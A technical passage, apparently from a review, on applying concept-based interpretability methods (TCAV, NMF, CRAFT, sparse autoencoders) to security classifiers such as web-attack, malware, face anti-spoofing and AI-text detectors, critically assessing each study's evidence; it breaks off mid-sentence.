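Marmello tried TCAV on the two RoBERTa classifiers, one that labels attacks in HTTP requests and one that identifies programming languages. Robinson and colleagues had already used TCAV in 2024 to check network-attack concepts they had defined with SHAP. Marmello considered Robinson's approach unsuitable for language models because their inputs vary in length.

For the security classifier, Marmello defined five concepts with around 50 examples each: IP addresses, HTTP methods, host names, injection, and path traversal (strings such as "../"). The concepts for the programming-language classifier were comments, function declarations in general, and function declarations in particular languages, with 300 examples sampled for each.

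A language model produces one activation per token, whereas a linear separator needs an input of fixed size. An earlier version of TCAV for text used only the activation of a special token at the start of the input, which the classifier uses for its decision. Marmello wanted to examine all the tokens and tried three ways of handling the varying length:

- **Truncated:** cut every sample to the length of the longest concept example. This may remove the part of a request that contains the attack.
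- **Padded:** extend every sample to the model's maximum length with empty tokens. Short concept examples are then mostly padding, with the concept always at the start.
- **Average:** average the activations. This avoids problems with position but may lose information.

Marmello ran each test 30 times and accepted a concept only if its scores differed from a random baseline with p below 0.0001.

In the security classifier, the path traversal concept had no noticeable influence on the directory-traversal label, the attack class it was meant to match. The concepts for IP addresses and HTTP methods had no noticeable influence either. Results for the programming-language classifier looked more promising at first. With padding, the concept for PHP function declarations scored close to 1 for the PHP class at every layer and in every run.

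Yet no concept passed the significance test in either classifier, with either truncation or padding. A score close to 1 in all 30 runs would probably pass unless random CAVs also tended to score high. The PHP result may therefore reflect how the classifier's gradients align and have little connection to function declarations.

Only averaging produced concepts that passed, but its scores were the least consistent between runs. Marmello checked these CAVs by calculating a sensitivity for each token. In the last layer, only the special token at the start had a value, as expected from the classifier's design. In layer 4 of the programming-language classifier, the top tokens for "comments" included a full stop, a closing brace and "finalize", none of which came from a comment. The word "The" in a real comment had a slightly negative value. The CAV for Python function declarations responded to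 the first token of a JavaScript sample, and the path-traversal CAV did not respond to a request that clearly contained path traversal.

### Why the test may have failed

Marmello concluded that TCAV does not suit natural language processing. That is broader than the evidence supports, because several other explanations are possible.

The security classifier may not represent path traversal at all, though Marmello's attributions make this somewhat less likely. Averaged over the test requests, SHAP ranked "../" second among the tokens that favoured the directory-traversal label, behind "path", so the classifier seems to respond to the string at least some of the time. But it could respond to those three characters without having a general concept of leaving the permitted folder, and the test set had only 31 directory-traversal requests.

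Poor accuracy can't fully explain why the concepts failed, because the programming-language classifier is almost always right and its concepts failed in much the same way. Poor accuracy may still contribute, since a classifier that often chooses the wrong label may have learned few useful concepts.

The classifier may also represent the concept in a way that a single direction can't capture. The string "../" is common in harmless relative links but becomes suspicious next to something like the name of a password file. A classifier that learned such combinations might place traversal attacks in several separate regions of activation space. Concept activation regions, an extension of CAVs that Wenkmann and Garreau also tested, allow a curved boundary. An analyst could fit a flat and a curved boundary to the same activations. If the curved one is much more accurate on held-back examples, a linear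 CAV is unsuitable for that concept.

The way the method was adapted to text is probably the main cause. Marmello's concept examples were mostly short fragments, while the classifiers were trained on whole requests and functions. A separator can tell a padded fragment from a full request by length alone. Wenkmann and Garreau found that CAVs for groups of adjectives in a BERT-based sentiment classifier became steadily more stable with more random examples, so text itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. However, a stable CAV can represent the wrong concept.

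A fairer test would compare complete requests containing a traversal string with copies that have an ordinary path of similar length in its place. The two sets would then differ in little except the concept. If the CAV still had no influence on the directory-traversal label, the more likely explanation would be a problem in the classifier.

### Examples for a malware concept

To test a malware detector for the concept of code injection, an analyst first needs programs that inject code. Thirty pictures were enough for one concept in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples. Both figures come from image models, so a malware concept may need more. An analyst could find candidates with capa's rules and confirm some by running them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The set should cover many malware families, compilers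 and packers, and include harmless programs that inject code, such as some debuggers and security tools.

Suitable negatives are harder to find. appliedAI's TransferLab warns in its summary of *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that a CAV for "male" may represent "human with suit" if the counterexamples are chosen carelessly. An analyst would make the equivalent mistake by using malicious programs that inject code as positives and mostly benign files as negatives. The resulting CAV would point towards "malicious", and almost any concept built this way would appear to raise the malware score.

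An analyst also can't easily confirm that a program does not inject code. A packed program may hide the relevant functions from capa, and a sandbox records only what the program did during a single run. Some programs in the reference set may therefore inject code without the analyst knowing, which would weaken the contrast the CAV is supposed to capture.

Schnoor and colleagues' bird experiment suggests a way to reduce such confounding. Within each species, they compared birds that had an attribute with birds that lacked it, then averaged the differences, weighting each species equally. An analyst could do the same within malware families, comparing members that inject code with members that don't. But members of a family often behave alike, so many families would provide no contrast.

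An analyst can create matched pairs for a detector that receives only imported function names by deleting names such as WriteProcessMemory and CreateRemoteThread from each list. The edited program wouldn't work, but that doesn't matter because the detector never runs it. However, the edited list may look unlike that of any real program. Matched pairs are harder to make for raw-byte detectors, because removing a routine can shift everything after it, and the CAV may reflect that shift as well. If matched pairs are unavailable, the analyst can repeat the test with several reference sets, such as benign files, packed malware and malware from the same families. If the TCAV score is above 0.5 with some sets and below it with others, the analyst should not interpret it as evidence about code injection.

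## How can concepts be found in a detector's activations without labels?

TCAV can only test concepts that the analyst already has in mind. If a detector relies on something nobody thought of, such as a missing digital signature, testing it for "code injection" won't reveal that. Discovery methods instead find patterns in the activations first and leave naming them until afterwards. These methods still need the detector's weights and a good collection of files to run through it.

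### Reading one unit at a time

The simplest place to look is a single unit of the network, or a single filter in a convolutional layer. Raff and colleagues designed MalConv to allow this. Its convolutional layer has 128 filters, which scan a program in windows of 500 bytes, and global max-pooling then keeps only each filter's strongest response. Each filter therefore points to one window, so an analyst has at most 128 windows to examine in a program of two million bytes. The sign of a filter's contribution shows whether its window counted towards "malicious" or "benign".

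Raff and colleagues did this for 224 test files and used a parser to find which part of the file each window came from. The PE header, which describes the file's layout, held 61% of the windows that counted towards "malicious" (15,871 of 26,232) and 58% of those that counted towards "benign" (11,183 of 19,290). Sections that normally contain executable code held another 13% and 15%, respectively. Older detectors based on short byte sequences had taken almost all their information from the header, so MalConv used a wider range of evidence. Windows in UPX1, a section that a common packing program creates, counted towards both classes. The model may therefore have avoided treating every packed file as malware.

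This analysis shows where a filter responds but not what it responds to. For example, a 500-byte window in the header can contain a checksum, a timestamp and the start of a section list, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, tried to recover the meanings as well. Their detector reads the first 100 kilobytes of a Windows program through five convolutional layers. The first layer has 96 filters, each only 11 bytes wide. They trained three versions:

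- **Small:** 7.27 million files, half of them malware.
- **Baseline:** 15.62 million files, a fifth of them malware.
- **Baseline with dropout:** the same files, with random units switched off during training to discourage overfitting.

One study recorded the 100 strongest first-layer activations in each of 4,000 files and found that most came from a single filter. It then took six files from the WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit ransomware families and disassembled the places where the most active filters fired.

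The filters fired mainly on text strings and instruction sequences. One filter in the small model fired on the names of encryption functions. A filter in the baseline model fired where the program pushes several values onto the stack and then calls a function, as Windows programs do for many API calls. A filter in the dropout model fired only on the word "Directory".

The first of these filters matched a few characters, including "C" and "r", so it could fire on many similar names, although an analyst might call it "encryption". The filters also couldn't connect the name of an imported function with any calls to it in the program.

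Coull and Gardner also traced the final score back to the bytes, using a method that combines SHAP with integrated gradients. The instruction sequences no longer appeared as important evidence. The important evidence included a checksum of zero, which the small and baseline models relied on, and the absence of the directory that signed files contain. One strong sign of a benign file was the Rich header, a block that only Microsoft's linker adds. Its contents are encrypted, so Coull and Gardner believe the detector infers its presence from the position of the text that follows it. A fair amount of malware comes from other companies' build tools, which would make the header a useful clue. But it is a shortcut, because using Microsoft's linker doesn't make a program harmless.

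A filter can be easy to interpret and still have little effect on the verdict. Coull and Gardner did not switch filters off to see whether the verdict changed, and their detailed interpretations come from only six ransomware files. They contrast their results with those of Demetrio and colleagues, who found that nearly all of MalConv's most influential activations were in the header and saw little meaning in them. Their finding is compatible with Raff's 58–61% if the header windows influenced the verdict more than the others, since Raff counted all windows equally.

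Units beyond the first layer can be harder to interpret. Briguglio and Saad (2020), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis*, trained a small network to sort malware into nine families according to which of 9,980 six-byte sequences a file contains. For one file, layer-wise relevance propagation identified one hidden unit as by far the most relevant. But that unit gave nearly equal weight to many sequences, such as 230000001900, with no obvious theme. Briguglio and Saad could trace a sequence to a few lines of assembly code in a particular file, but found it hard to say what the sequence meant in general.

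All three studies are now fairly old, and none of them examined a transformer.

### Clusters of similar pieces

A concept may be spread over many units, and then no single unit will reveal it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, therefore compared whole activations. Their method, ACE, explains one class of an image classifier at a time:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
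2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the empty space with grey, and record its activation.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that come from only one or a few images.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples and calculate its TCAV score.

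For police vans, the important clusters included the tyres and the police logo, while asphalt mattered little. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked as more important than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. An analyst might not have thought to test for this kind of shortcut.

People found ACE's clusters coherent. About 30 participants looked at sets of six segments, one of which came from a different concept, and picked the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. But ACE sometimes returned duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The grey filling can also affect the activations, and each segment can belong to only one cluster.

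### Splitting activations into parts

Matrix factorisation removes that last restriction by treating each activation as a mixture. The usual choice is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Let A be a table with one activation per row, n rows in all, with p numbers in each. NMF looks for a small number r of parts, and for the amount of each part in each row, so that the mixtures come as close as possible to the originals:

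minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The squared double bars stand for the sum of all squared differences. Each of the r columns of W is a part, which is a direction in activation space, like a CAV. Each row of U lists the amount of each part for one input.

Suppose three invented programs have the activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2). Two parts are enough to rebuild them exactly:

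| Program | Activation | Amount of (1, 0, 1) | Amount of (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (2, 3, 2) | 2 | 3 |

If programs 1 and 3 inject code and programs 2 and 3 are packed, the analyst might call the first part "code injection" and the second "packed". With two clusters, k-means would instead group programs 2 and 3 around the centre (1, 3, 1), a blend that matches neither description.

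Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) doesn't allow negative amounts, so parts combine without cancelling each other out. Many networks also set all negative values in a layer to zero, and *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) gives this as the reason NMF suits them.

The parts NMF finds depend heavily on which programs the analyst includes. Suppose there were only two programs, with activations (2, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 2), and both were packed and both injected code. The parts in the table would fit these activations exactly, but so would the two activations themselves, used as parts, and NMF has no criterion for choosing between the two answers. To separate "code injection" from "packed", the analyst needs some programs that show one without the other.

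Two methods apply factorisation to image classifiers. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced ICE, which leaves the images whole. A convolutional layer produces a vector for each position in the image, and ICE uses each vector as a row of A. *CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, returns to cutting up images, but uses random rectangular crops because image classifiers are often trained on such crops. To explain a class, it collects every image that the network assigned to that class, including those it misclassified.

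The ICE paper compared NMF with k-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), a factorisation that allows negative values. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. In a separate test, people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples it matched. On a ResNet50 network trained on everyday photographs, they were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA, against 20% for guessing. NMF's advantage over PCA held in all three test settings, but its advantage over k-means was statistically significant in only one.

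### Which parts affect the verdict

A pattern that recurs in the activations may have little effect on the output. *Why Fake?* (2026) reports that five of the concepts discovered in a deepfake detector pushed strongly towards "real", while four others had a negligible effect.

Importance is easiest to calculate when only averaging and one linear layer follow the chosen layer, the recommended setting for ICE, because each part then has a fixed weight. If the final weights in the example are (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), one unit of the first part adds 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to the malware score, and one unit of the second adds 0.2. Program 3 gets 2 · 0.6 + 3 · 0.2 = 1.8, the same score the linear layer would compute directly from (2, 3, 2). The analyst learns more from these weights than from a TCAV score, which could only be 0 or 1 here.

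At earlier layers, ICE averages gradients, much as TCAV does. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) contrasts this with CRAFT, which uses Sobol indices. CRAFT multiplies each part's amount by a random number mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and runs the rest of the network to get an output Y. After many repetitions, the importance of part i is

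Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y when only mᵢ changes) ] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the output's variation that involves part i, either alone or in combination with other parts.

If the output is Y = m₁ + m₂, each part contributes separately and both Sobol indices are 0.5. If the output is Y = m₁ · m₂, the detector responds only to the combination, and both indices are 4/7, or about 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each index includes the joint effect. SHAP gave identical scores to two invented detectors that differed in just this way. However, a Sobol index has no sign, so the analyst needs another check to learn whether a part makes a file look malicious or harmless.

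Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance from more than 100,000 images, and the class score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. In FACE, Bhusal and colleagues add a term to the NMF objective to keep the predictions from the rebuilt activations close to the original predictions.

### Choosing a layer, a number and a name

The analyst has to choose the number of parts. With one part, NMF would have to blend "code injection" and "packed" in the example. With three, it could make each program its own part. The ICE paper tested 5 to 50 parts per class, and more parts gave a closer match to the original network. With 30 or more, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2–5%. However, the paper showed people only the five most important of ten parts, since somebody has to look at each one. CRAFT used 25 parts throughout.

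ICE uses the last convolutional layer, where concepts tend to be most abstract. CRAFT also starts near the output, but if a concept seems to mix several things, the analyst can break it down further. To do this, the analyst takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's components. In an odd-one-out test, this raised the accuracy of people without machine-learning expertise from 61% to 67%. The improvement for experts, from 70% to 75%, was not statistically significant.

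People name each part by looking at the inputs that contain the most of it and deciding what those inputs have in common. Agreement on names is moderate even for photographs. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each ACE concept in one word, an average of 56% chose the most popular word or a synonym. Fel and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix to *CRAFT* (2022) that some concepts are hard to label and that choosing a label invites confirmation bias. They also warn that NMF may not have a unique solution, although their own results varied little between runs.

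Fel and colleagues tested whether the concepts were useful by showing people explanations and asking them to predict the network's output on new images. For a network that confused huskies with wolves because of a bias in its training data, people who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted 1.53 times as accurately as people who saw none. For two similar species of fox, they predicted only 0.87 times as accurately, so the explanations seem to have hindered them. None of the attribution methods tested helped with the foxes either. An analyst comparing two closely related malware families might face a similar problem.

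### A security example: fake faces

Face recognition systems need a detector that rejects attackers who hold up a photograph or screen in place of a real face. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied factorisation to such a detector in *Concept Discovery in Deep Neural Networks for Explainable Face Anti-Spoofing*. Their method, SPED, works on an already trained detector and does not change its accuracy.

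SPED takes a set of attack images, crops them as CRAFT does, and averages each crop's activations. It then uses semi-NMF, in which the amounts must still be non-negative but the parts may contain negative numbers:

minimise ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0

SPED can be used on layers whose activations can fall below zero. It alternates between solving for the concepts with their amounts fixed and updating the amounts with the concepts fixed. It ranks the concepts by Sobol index. To explain a new image, it keeps the concepts fixed and calculates how much of each one is present at every position, which gives a separate heatmap for each.

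The images came from CASIA-FASD, a dataset with three kinds of attack: bent photographs, photographs with holes cut in them, and videos played on a screen. SPED found four concepts with clear meanings: a hand clutching the photograph, a cut hole, the edge of the photograph, and the border of an iPad. The explanation marked the hand, the hole and the edge in one attack image, and the hand and the iPad border in another.

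To evaluate the heatmaps, experts outlined these four kinds of evidence, producing 56 pairs of images and annotations. Zhang and colleagues took the top 30% of pixels in each heatmap and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared with the experts' outline divided by the total area that the two cover. A small outline can never score well this way, so they also divided the IoU by its highest possible value:

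nIoU = IoU · max(x, y) / min(x, y)

Here x is the share of the image that the heatmap marks, and y is the share inside the outline. They compared SPED with six heatmap methods, including GradCAM, a widely used gradient-based one. The table shows the best score that any of the six achieved in each column:

| Evidence | IoU, SPED | IoU, best other | nIoU, SPED | nIoU, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
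| Clutching hand | 0.207 | 0.109 | 0.825 | 0.420 |
| Cut hole | 0.024 | 0.016 | 1.000 | 0.576 |
| Photo edge | 0.321 | 0.239 | 0.405 | 0.258 |
| iPad border | 0.117 | 0.105 | 0.473 | 0.464 |

SPED came first every time, though only barely for iPad borders. For cut holes, its perfect nIoU means that the marked area always included the whole hole, but its IoU of 0.024 means that the hole filled only about 2% of that area.

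The comparison also favours SPED because it produces one heatmap per concept, while the other methods produce a single heatmap for the whole decision. If an image contains both a hand and a hole, a heatmap that correctly marks both loses points on each. One of the six, RandomCAM, combines the network's internal maps with random weights, yet it scored 0.440 for cut holes, compared with 0.156 for GradCAM. A method can evidently do fairly well on this benchmark without reflecting the detector's reasons.

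More fundamentally, the benchmark measures plausibility, meaning agreement with experts. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the detector would accept the photograph if the "clutching hand" concept were removed from the activations. They also don't name the network, the layer or the number of parts, so the result would be hard to reproduce. The work is still useful because it shows that factorisation can find recognisable signs of an attack in a security model, at least when those signs are visible objects.

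### From images to programs

Anyone can recognise a hand in a crop of a photograph, but the equivalent crop of a program is a run of bytes, from which an analyst can learn very little until a tool has disassembled it or worked out which part of the file it belongs to. The same byte value may be text, machine code or part of an icon, depending on its position.

In detectors that receive EMBER's file statistics, a part has no location in the file. It might correspond to high entropy and raised values in a few hash bins, and the analyst would have to know what kind of program has that profile. A detector like Delphi Scanner is probably the easiest case, because an analyst can read a short run of imported function names directly.

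NMF can also be used on networks whose inputs are not photographs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied it to the activations of a chess-playing network. That network has one activation vector for each square of the board, so a person can see each part NMF finds as a pattern on a chessboard, but programs have no natural picture on which to show the parts.

Cropping is a bigger obstacle. Unlike part of a photograph, which is still a photograph, 10,000 bytes from the middle of a program don't form a program. They have no header, and their jumps and function calls lead to code that is no longer there. A raw-byte detector will still return an activation for them, but it was trained on whole files, so the activation may reveal little about how it processes those. Filling the gap with padding bytes could create the same bias as ACE's grey background.

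A crop also takes its label from the whole file, although most of a malicious program may be ordinary code. Raff and colleagues had this problem when they trained detectors on separate chunks of 500 to 10,000 bytes. Accuracy reached 95% at best, but often fell to 65–80% on new data, because the networks had memorised uninformative chunks.

No published study appears to have factorised the activations of a malware detector to find concepts. The closest work does something else:

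- *Semi-supervised Classification of Malware Families Under Extreme Class Imbalance* (2023) uses a hierarchical form of NMF, but as the classifier itself.
- The survey *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) describes a study that extracted a convolutional network's activations for sequences of machine instructions and compared them with LIME's scores, which is still a form of attribution.
- Demovič, Švec and colleagues (2025), in *On the Prospects of EL and ELU Concept Learners*, learn "concepts" from EMBER data, but only in the logical sense.

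Researchers have, however, applied sparse autoencoders, which use a much larger dictionary of directions, to a few security models.

ICE avoids the cropping problem because it factorises the vectors at each position and leaves the input whole. In MalConv, a program of two million bytes produces about 4,000 windows with 128 numbers each. An analyst could collect these vectors from many intact programs, factorise them, and disassemble the windows where each part is strongest. Running capa on the same programs would help name some of the parts. Semi-NMF would be safer if the layer produces negative values.

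Max-pooling complicates this plan by discarding all but one window per filter. A part that appears in thousands of windows, such as padding between sections, might never reach the final layers. The analyst could avoid this by factorising only the windows that survive pooling, at most 128 per file. Even then, the first parts found may be types of content, such as text and machine code, rather than behaviours. Raff and colleagues found that MalConv's activations fall into several distinct peaks, unlike the smooth distributions in image networks. They suspect the mixture of content types causes this.

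## What have sparse autoencoders found in security models?

The NMF studies described each class of images with 5 to 50 parts, but a detector may respond to far more patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, often thousands, using only a few at a time. Researchers have used SAEs to find recognisable concepts in models that detect hate speech, deepfakes, web attacks and AI-written text. None of these studies covered a malware detector, and it is often unclear whether the concepts they found affect the verdict.

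### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

In the image network Inception v1, a single unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) uses it as an example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs.

The usual explanation is superposition. A layer that produces 256 numbers has room for only 256 directions at right angles. A network can represent more concepts than that by letting their directions overlap. This reduces accuracy only slightly as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

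Suppose an invented detector has an activation of two numbers and represents three concepts:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Code injection | (1, 0) |
| Packing | (0, 1) |
| Keystroke logging | (0.6, 0.8) |

The first unit responds to code injection and keystroke logging, and the second to packing and keystroke logging. An analyst who examines each unit separately will find two confusing mixtures, although each of the three directions has a clear meaning.

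### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation a into a list z, usually longer than a, with one number for each latent (an entry in the dictionary). The decoder then rebuilds the activation from z:

z = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D z + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights E and D and the offsets b and c. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, comparable to a CAV or to a part in NMF. The SAE learns to minimise

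‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the balance between the two.

If a program's activation in the invented detector is (3, 4), an SAE with the three directions above could rebuild it exactly as either 3 units of code injection plus 4 of packing, or 5 units of keystroke logging, because 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The penalty is 7λ for the first answer and 5λ for the second, so training favours "keystroke logging". If the program is really packed and injects code, that explanation is wrong. Using a sparsity penalty means assuming that few concepts occur together, and malware that combines packing with several behaviours may violate that assumption.

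The penalty also pulls every latent towards zero, including those that should be active. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents for each activation, sets the rest to zero and trains on the reconstruction error alone. An analyst then knows how many latents to inspect, but k is the same for simple and complicated inputs. *SoftSAE* (2026) proposes selecting k dynamically.

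### How latents get their names

A new latent is only a number and a direction. An analyst can name it, as with an NMF part, from the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for this. In a classifier of news topics, one latent responds to sports statistics. The tool shows text snippets that activate this latent and lets the user enter new text to test a guess about what it responds to. It also plots the latent's activation against the probability of each class, which helps the user see the topics it is associated with.

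Describing tens of thousands of latents by hand is impractical, so researchers often use a language model. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite snippets from 10 documents for each latent, ranging from documents that didn't activate it to those that activated it most strongly. The model wrote a description of at most 20 words. It then processed 50 documents and predicted, from the description alone, how strongly each would activate the latent. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

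A description can score highly and still be too broad. Suppose a latent activates on "passwd" only when "../" comes before it, and every "passwd" in the collection follows "../". The description "the word passwd" would then score perfectly, even though the latent would not activate on a harmless request that contains the word without "../". Dugan and colleagues informally checked some of their descriptions by turning them into text-search patterns. About half matched their latents almost exactly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

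### Hate speech and deepfakes

Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) study SAEs on security classifiers most directly in *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*. They note that security tasks typically rely on smaller models than researchers usually study with SAEs, so they applied techniques developed for foundation models (large, general-purpose models) to classifiers fine-tuned to detect hate speech or deepfakes.

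Breuer and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produced meaningful concept explanations for security models. They consider the method promising, but they also identified critical challenges and concluded that it will not be useful for explaining these models until researchers have solved them.

### Web attacks

Marmello trained SAEs on the attack classifier and the programming-language classifier from the TCAV experiments. Each token's activation has 768 numbers, and the SAEs had between 768 and 24,576 latents. The thesis gives the total as 55 SAEs, although six sizes at each of eleven layers would make 66. The 258 test requests contain few tokens, so Marmello added 25,065 anomalous requests from CSIC 2010, a public dataset of web attacks.

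One latent in the attack classifier had a clear meaning. In an SAE with 12,288 latents on layer 8, latent 9570 activated on tokens from cross-site scripting. Its average activation was 0.43 on requests that the classifier assigned to that class, the highest of any latent for any class. Finding this latent required no labelled examples of the concept, whereas Marmello's TCAV test for path traversal failed even with them.

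Latent 2126 in the same SAE was among the three strongest for eight of the ten classes that the classifier predicted. Marmello interprets this as a sign that the classifier found few patterns specific to one kind of attack. That may be right, since the classifier also did poorly on the test requests. But a latent could also be strong for almost every class because it responds to something most requests contain, such as a standard header, and it would then explain little about how the classifier separates the classes.

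Marmello used TF-IDF, a score from text search, to find more specific latents. The score is high when a latent responds strongly to a token but is active on few tokens overall. For the programming-language classifier, the top tokens included keywords such as "func", "def" and "public". For the attack classifier, numbers and hexadecimal strings ranked highly at every layer. Tokens from SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a request, appeared consistently from layer 8 on but not at layers 6 and 7.

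Marmello suggests that the classifier may learn the relevance of SQL tokens between those layers. The pattern recurred across SAEs of different sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the tokens are in the input from the start, and the result shows only that some latents single them out by layer 8. It does not show that the verdict depends on those latents, and Marmello makes no claim about their importance for the classification.

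Most latents were harder to interpret. Many responded to a wide range of tokens, and larger dictionaries did not reliably produce clearer concepts. Grouping latents with similar directions sometimes brought related tokens together, but Marmello found no systematic way to identify the useful groups. The SAEs evidently did not separate everything that the classifier's units mix. Marmello suspects that the sparsity setting and dictionary sizes need more work.

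### What the removal test measured

Marmello then tested whether four of the latents mattered to the predictions. For each latent, it deleted the 50 tokens that activated the latent most strongly, or all the activating tokens if there were fewer than 50, and counted how many predictions changed. Deleting these tokens changed more predictions than deleting random tokens did.

This is weak evidence that the latents matter, because the test changes the input instead of changing the latent directly. Deleting "def" from a function also affects every other latent and unit that uses it. LIME had already shown that the programming-language classifier relies on "def", so the prediction might change even if the latent had no effect on it.

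The lists of tokens were also less specific than the names of the latents suggest. Marmello chose one latent for the words "throw" and "raise", which signal errors in code. But that latent's list also contained "end" and "def", two strong signs of Ruby, and deleting the listed tokens had a large effect on the Ruby class. Another latent seemed to represent the numbers from 01 to 08, but its list included "boot", "echo" and "src", which are related to code execution. Deleting randomly chosen tokens is a lenient comparison for lists like these. A stricter one would delete equally influential keywords that do not activate the latent.

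A more direct test leaves the input as it is and removes the latent's contribution from the activation:

a′ = a − zᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction, the i-th column of D. The analyst runs the rest of the classifier on a′ and compares h(a′) with h(a) to see how much the score depends on that contribution. For a language model, they would do this at every token where the latent is active.

### Bugs in Java code

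SAE latents can also serve as inputs to a new classifier. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, tried this with GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, two general-purpose language models that they did not train to find bugs. They ran buggy functions and their corrected versions through the models and published SAEs for them, then selected the latents whose activations differed most between the buggy and corrected versions. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to label functions as buggy or correct from those latents alone.

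They used three datasets and reported F1, a score that combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of bugs found):

| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 with SAE latents | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval, with inserted bugs | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

These scores beat those of three fine-tuned networks, GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT, but they are less impressive than this comparison suggests. Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so a classifier that labels every function buggy has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.67, the same as the best result on HumanEval. The score of 0.89 comes from the smallest dataset, which has 180 functions. A fifth of them, about 36, made up the test set.

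Melo and colleagues also don't compare the latents with the raw activations, so the good results may come entirely from the language models rather than the SAEs. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that latents outperformed raw activations on safety-critical text classification. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier work in which latents did about as well as raw activations, but no better.

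It is also unclear what the latents represent. One latent in GPT-2 Small was strongly active where a function pieced together a database address, and the bug was a misplaced slash in that address. The latent could represent faulty code, or just the joining of strings. The corrected version joins the same strings, so we can't tell which from the latent's activity on the buggy version alone. Melo and colleagues warn that their latents may reflect superficial patterns, because SAEs trained on untrained networks can look just as interpretable. Most of the bugs are ordinary programming errors rather than security vulnerabilities.

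### Detectors of AI-written text

Dugan and colleagues report the most detailed results for a detector. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2-2B to recognise AI-written text, using about 610,000 documents, and adapted SAEs to four of its layers. For each document, they recorded every latent's highest activation on any token. They kept only latents whose descriptions scored above 0.7, then trained a logistic regression to make the final decision using a weighted sum, so an auditor can read every term.

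They also built a version on the language model before it was fine-tuned for detection. The table compares both versions with the fine-tuned detector and with gram2vec, a classifier that uses more than 930 measures of style and grammar. All figures are percentages. The last column shows the share of AI-written texts each method detects when it wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

| Detector | F1, familiar data | F1, new data (COLING) | F1, new data (RAID) | Detected at 5% false alarms (RAID) |
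|---|---|---|---|---|
| gram2vec | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 | 74.9 |
| SAEs on fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 | 64.5 |
| SAEs on original Gemma, adapted to the task's texts | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 84.4 |

The SAEs on the fine-tuned model nearly match its F1 on familiar data, so the readable latents retain most of the information the detector needs. But on RAID, the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate falls from 74.9% to 64.5%. Such a loss would be serious in a malware detector, which has to keep false alarms rare. The version on the original Gemma performs best on new data, but it can't explain an existing detector because it isn't based on one.

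The latents were most informative on academic peer reviews, where every detector that Dugan and colleagues trained was almost perfect. To find out why, they set latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in the output of the logistic regression. This is exactly the kind of direct change that Marmello's test lacked, although it was made to the new classifier and not to the fine-tuned Gemma. Four of the most influential latents were:

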